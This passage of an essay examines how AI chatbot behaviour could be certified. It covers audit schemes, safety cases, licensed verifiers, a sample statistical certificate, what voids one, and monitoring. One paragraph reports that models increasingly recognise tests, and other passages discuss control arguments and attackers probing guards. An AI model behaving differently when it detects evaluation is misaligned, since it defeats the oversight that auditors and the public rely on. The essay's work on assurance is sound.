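4. If at least one complete route through the map remains, the authority can award a certificate. It contains the map, the completed routes and the evidence.

Including the map is useful because readers can compare what the laboratory verified with what it might have verified. The weak point is the fourth step. In one experiment, Bena and colleagues had two code-writing models produce files that tell a computer cluster how to run a program. Each model wrote ten files for each version of the prompt and passed if at least one file contained three required protections. Qwen3-Coder included all three every time. With one version of the prompt, CodeLlama passed even though nine of its ten files lacked at least one protection.

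This rule makes sense if the application itself generates ten files, checks them and uses a good one. Even then, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of producing no good file in ten attempts. For a content policy, the rule would be useless, since a chatbot that revealed Jane Doe's address in nine of ten attempts would pass.

Another experiment tested whether a model's recommendations depend on the order of its options. The researchers asked four models to pick the most relevant security checks from a list, then shuffled the list and asked again. On average, the share of recommendations that changed ranged from 52% for Gemma 3 to 76% for DeepSeek-R1. With lists of 50 or more options, DeepSeek-R1 changed 85% of its choices, compared with about 88% expected from picking at random. All the options suited the scenario, so there may have been no clear best choice, but the result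 hardly supports a claim of resilience.

Bena and colleagues describe a certificate for "resilience to order bias" for an application built on Mistral Large, with a measured bias of 64%. The scheme lets the authority decide whether to set a maximum for the measured bias. The problem is visible in the evidence, but someone who read only the name of the property would think the application was resilient to order bias.

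If a developer keeps its training secret, the scheme leaves training out or relies on the available documents. Bena and colleagues also acknowledge that the authority has to list every acceptable behaviour by hand, and that the rules for handling a certificate after it is issued are still future work.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator writes the case and the regulator examines it. A safety case is more flexible than a fixed list of tests because the operator can combine several kinds of evidence.

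For the chatbot, the main claim might be that it rarely reveals private addresses while it serves logged-in customers. The supporting claims could be:

- The model can't retrieve another customer's record. A proof about the query monitor supports this, along with an inspection of every other route to the data.
- It rarely reveals addresses that it learned in training or guessed. A random sample of ordinary traffic supports this.
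- Determined attackers obtain few addresses. Attempts by hired testers support this, though weakly, because a real attacker may be more skilled.
- If the configuration or traffic changes, the company will notice and withdraw the certificate. A rehearsal supports this.

Setting out the argument this way lets a critic see which claims to challenge. If the chatbot can search a backup of the customer database, the first claim fails, however good the proof about the monitor is. A single pass mark would not show that the argument depends on there being no such backup.

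In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI and sorted the main arguments into four types. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. The query monitor supports a control argument on a much smaller scale. For rules about insults or dangerous advice, the developer has to argue from how the model tends to behave, which is harder to support.

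The danger of a safety case is that its author sets out to persuade. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, which had turned its safety case into a paperwork exercise. A company's safety case for a chatbot could easily become one too if nobody outside the company has the job of looking for flaws in it.

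### Who should do the auditing

One proposal is to create a market of licensed verifiers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom has argued for another. Scholl summarises the plan and then argues against it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set standards for outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers who choose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits, and verifiers that fail to uphold the standards could lose their licences.

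The approach is attractive because legislators decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists compete to find better ways of measuring it. Freedman also hopes to keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took up parts of the idea. The original version of SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency that also takes reports of misconduct.

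Scholl objects to verifiers being paid by the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later, while the loss of business was immediate. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete in the same way, offering the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. An AI system's customers may not object, because many of the people it could harm are not among them.

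Penalties for auditors can be small. The accountants for FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl argues it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science.

The analogy is strong for claims about rare disasters, which nobody can check until it's too late, but weaker for a claim like the one about Jane Doe's address. If a regulator can obtain the prompts and the configuration, it can repeat a test of 30,000 prompts for about $300 and catch a careless verifier within days. Licensing could therefore work reasonably well for narrow, repeatable claims, provided the regulator repeats some of the tests and the developer discloses every audit it commissions. Without that disclosure, the developer could hire ten auditors and publish only the best report, which would have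 the same effect as restarting a failed test.

Desai (2026), who runs the AI assurance firm Schellman and so has an interest in the outcome, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might examine controls it helped design, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants reports to state what the evaluator left out. This would help even if every auditor were honest, because evaluators told NPR that it is hard to generalise beyond the settings they test.

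Another of their concerns is that models increasingly recognise tests. An assessor can make recognition less likely by using prompts from real logs, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary use than prompts written for an evaluation. The assessor can also run them through the normal service, so that nothing in the system prompt or the available tools reveals the test.

### A model certificate

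Suppose an assessor draws 30,000 prompts from the chatbot's traffic and finds two violations. The certificate might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For prompts drawn at random from the November 2026 log, at most 0.026% of responses contain a private email address. The confidence level is 95%, on the condition that the judge detects at least 80% of violations. |
| Configuration | Weights with the attached checksum; system prompt 14; response guard 2.3; temperature 1; responses of up to 500 tokens; serving software 5.1; access only to the logged-in customer's record. |
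| Policy | Email address rule, version 4, with the list of public addresses dated 1 November 2026. Telephone numbers and hints about addresses are outside the rule. |
| Judge | Version 7, which reads one visible response at a time. Two people confirm every flag. The judge detected 40 of 50 known violations. |
| Distribution | 30,000 independent draws, with equal chances, from one million logged prompts, each with its earlier conversation. |
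| Result | Two confirmed violations. The assessor fixed the plan in advance and ran no other tests. |
| Attackers | No claim. The test measured ordinary use and says nothing about people who search for prompts that work. |
| Expiry | 7 March 2027, or earlier if the configuration, policy or pattern of use changes. |

The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for two violations in 30,000 is about 0.021%. Because people discard the false alarms, the assessor only has to correct for violations the judge misses. If the judge detects 80% of violations, dividing by 0.8 raises the limit to 0.026%. The claim includes the condition that the judge detects at least 80% because the corrected limit depends on it.

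The assessor could remove the condition by allowing for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity. The judge detected 40 of 50 known violations, which is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as about 66%. If the assessor splits the permitted 5% error equally between the sample and the judge, the limit becomes about 0.036%. This version is safer to publish because readers tend to skip conditions. It still assumes that the 50 known violations resemble those that occur in service.

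At a million responses a month, a rate of 0.026% means up to 260 leaked addresses, although the observed rate would produce about 67. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same judge, the company would have needed about 79,000 prompts with no more than two violations. At the observed rate, a sample that large would contain about five violations, so the chatbot would probably fail.

The certificate should include the entry on attackers, even if it may look like an admission of weakness, because without it a customer could read 0.026% as the chance that a stalker succeeds. If hired testers had spent 40 hours attacking the chatbot, the certificate could report their results separately, along with their methods and level of access. It shouldn't combine their attempts with the random sample, because the two weren't drawn from the same distribution.

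A rule's policy entry needs to be longer when the rule covers content that nobody can define as precisely as an email address. For "dangerous advice", for example, the assessor would attach the reviewers' instructions and report how often the reviewers disagreed.

### What makes a certificate void

New weights void the certificate, even if the new model is better on average, because any response can change. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, also voids it. Bena and colleagues cite evidence that adding a small share of safety examples during fine-tuning can make a model significantly safer. An assessor therefore can't assume that a small change to the training data has only a small effect on violations.

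The system prompt is part of every input, so changing one sentence of it changes every input the assessor tested. The assessor can reuse the test prompts in the log but has to generate and judge new responses, which costs another $300.

Checking the judge on the new version can take far more work. To measure its sensitivity to natural violations, the assessor needs a sample of them. At about one violation per 15,000 responses, finding 50 takes about 750,000 responses. People would have to read them all, because the responses the judge flags don't include the violations it misses. At a minute per response, that is 12,500 hours. In practice, an assessor would write artificial violations or provoke real ones with attacks, and then hope that the judge handles natural ones equally well.

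Updates to the serving software are easy to overlook because the developer may regard them as invisible to users. A faster version might round numbers differently and so slightly shift the probability of each token. If the total shift at each step is at most one in a million, the probability of a violation over 500 tokens can change by up to 0.05 percentage points, nearly twice the certified rate. The real effect would usually be much smaller, but the assessor can't rule out the worst case without more information about the update, so it is simpler to run the sample again.

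A change in how people use the chatbot can invalidate the certificate even if the company changes nothing. In the worst case, every prompt of a new kind leads to a violation. A company that has certified a violation rate of 0.026% and can tolerate 0.1% can then let unfamiliar prompts make up at most about 0.074% of the total, or 740 in a million. Few companies could detect a change that small, so the practical solution is to draw a new sample regularly, and immediately after an event such as opening the chatbot to a new country.

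Some changes don't require a new test. Suppose the company updates the guard to block more responses, in addition to all those it blocked before, and users see a fixed refusal in place of each blocked response. On the same prompts, this update can't increase the share of responses that contain an address, so the assessor can extend the old certificate after checking the new code. This reasoning fails if the software generates another response after blocking one, because the new response might contain an address.

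The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Certificates from outside assessors can last up to four years for the listed sensitive uses and five for regulated products, which seems far too long for the statistical claim about the chatbot. Desai mentions a new commercial scheme for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter. If a company edits its system prompt every week, quarterly tests would still leave most versions untested.

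### Monitoring and updating

NIST bases its advice on Vassilev's proof. The proof doesn't establish that every guard has a hole, but the advice makes sense without it. NIST recommends that teams of testers constantly look for new prompts that break the system, that developers update the guards against whatever the testers find, and that the operator prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A one-time approval wouldn't account for attacks invented after it was given.

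Weekly updates conflict with certification because each one changes the configuration, so the chatbot in use may never be the version named on its certificate. The company can avoid this by testing each version before release. The prompts cost $300 a week, or $15,600 a year, which is less than the salary of one full-time tester. The company should publish every weekly result, because two or three of the 52 tests would probably pass by chance even if the true rate stayed just above the permitted limit all year.

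Monitoring live traffic catches problems that the release tests miss. Suppose the company judges 1,000 randomly chosen responses a day and raises an alarm if a week's sample contains at least three violations. With a perfect judge and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a false alarm occurs in about 3% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the alarm has a 97% chance of going off within a week. By then, the chatbot may have given out about 230 addresses. The company also has to store and examine customers' conversations, even though the monitoring is meant to protect privacy.

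Updates can also block harmless messages from ordinary users. For example, a new rule against spelled-out addresses might block "Meet me at the office, second dot on the map". The developer therefore has to test each update on harmless prompts as well as on attacks. Otherwise, the guard could gradually become so strict that customers stop using the chatbot.

The database monitor needs much less of this work because it doesn't interpret language. The company still has to fix bugs and check new routes to the data, but moving a rule from the text filter to the access controls can save money every year.

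For the rules that remain, NIST wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev concedes that this may be expensive and that it provides only partial security. It is also hard to know when a company has spent enough, since a stranger may give up after ten minutes while a stalker who wants Jane Doe's address may try for weeks. Vassilev adds that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon use it against others with the same weakness. A certificate may therefore need review after an incident at another company that uses the same model, even if monitoring of the chatbot itself has shown no problem.
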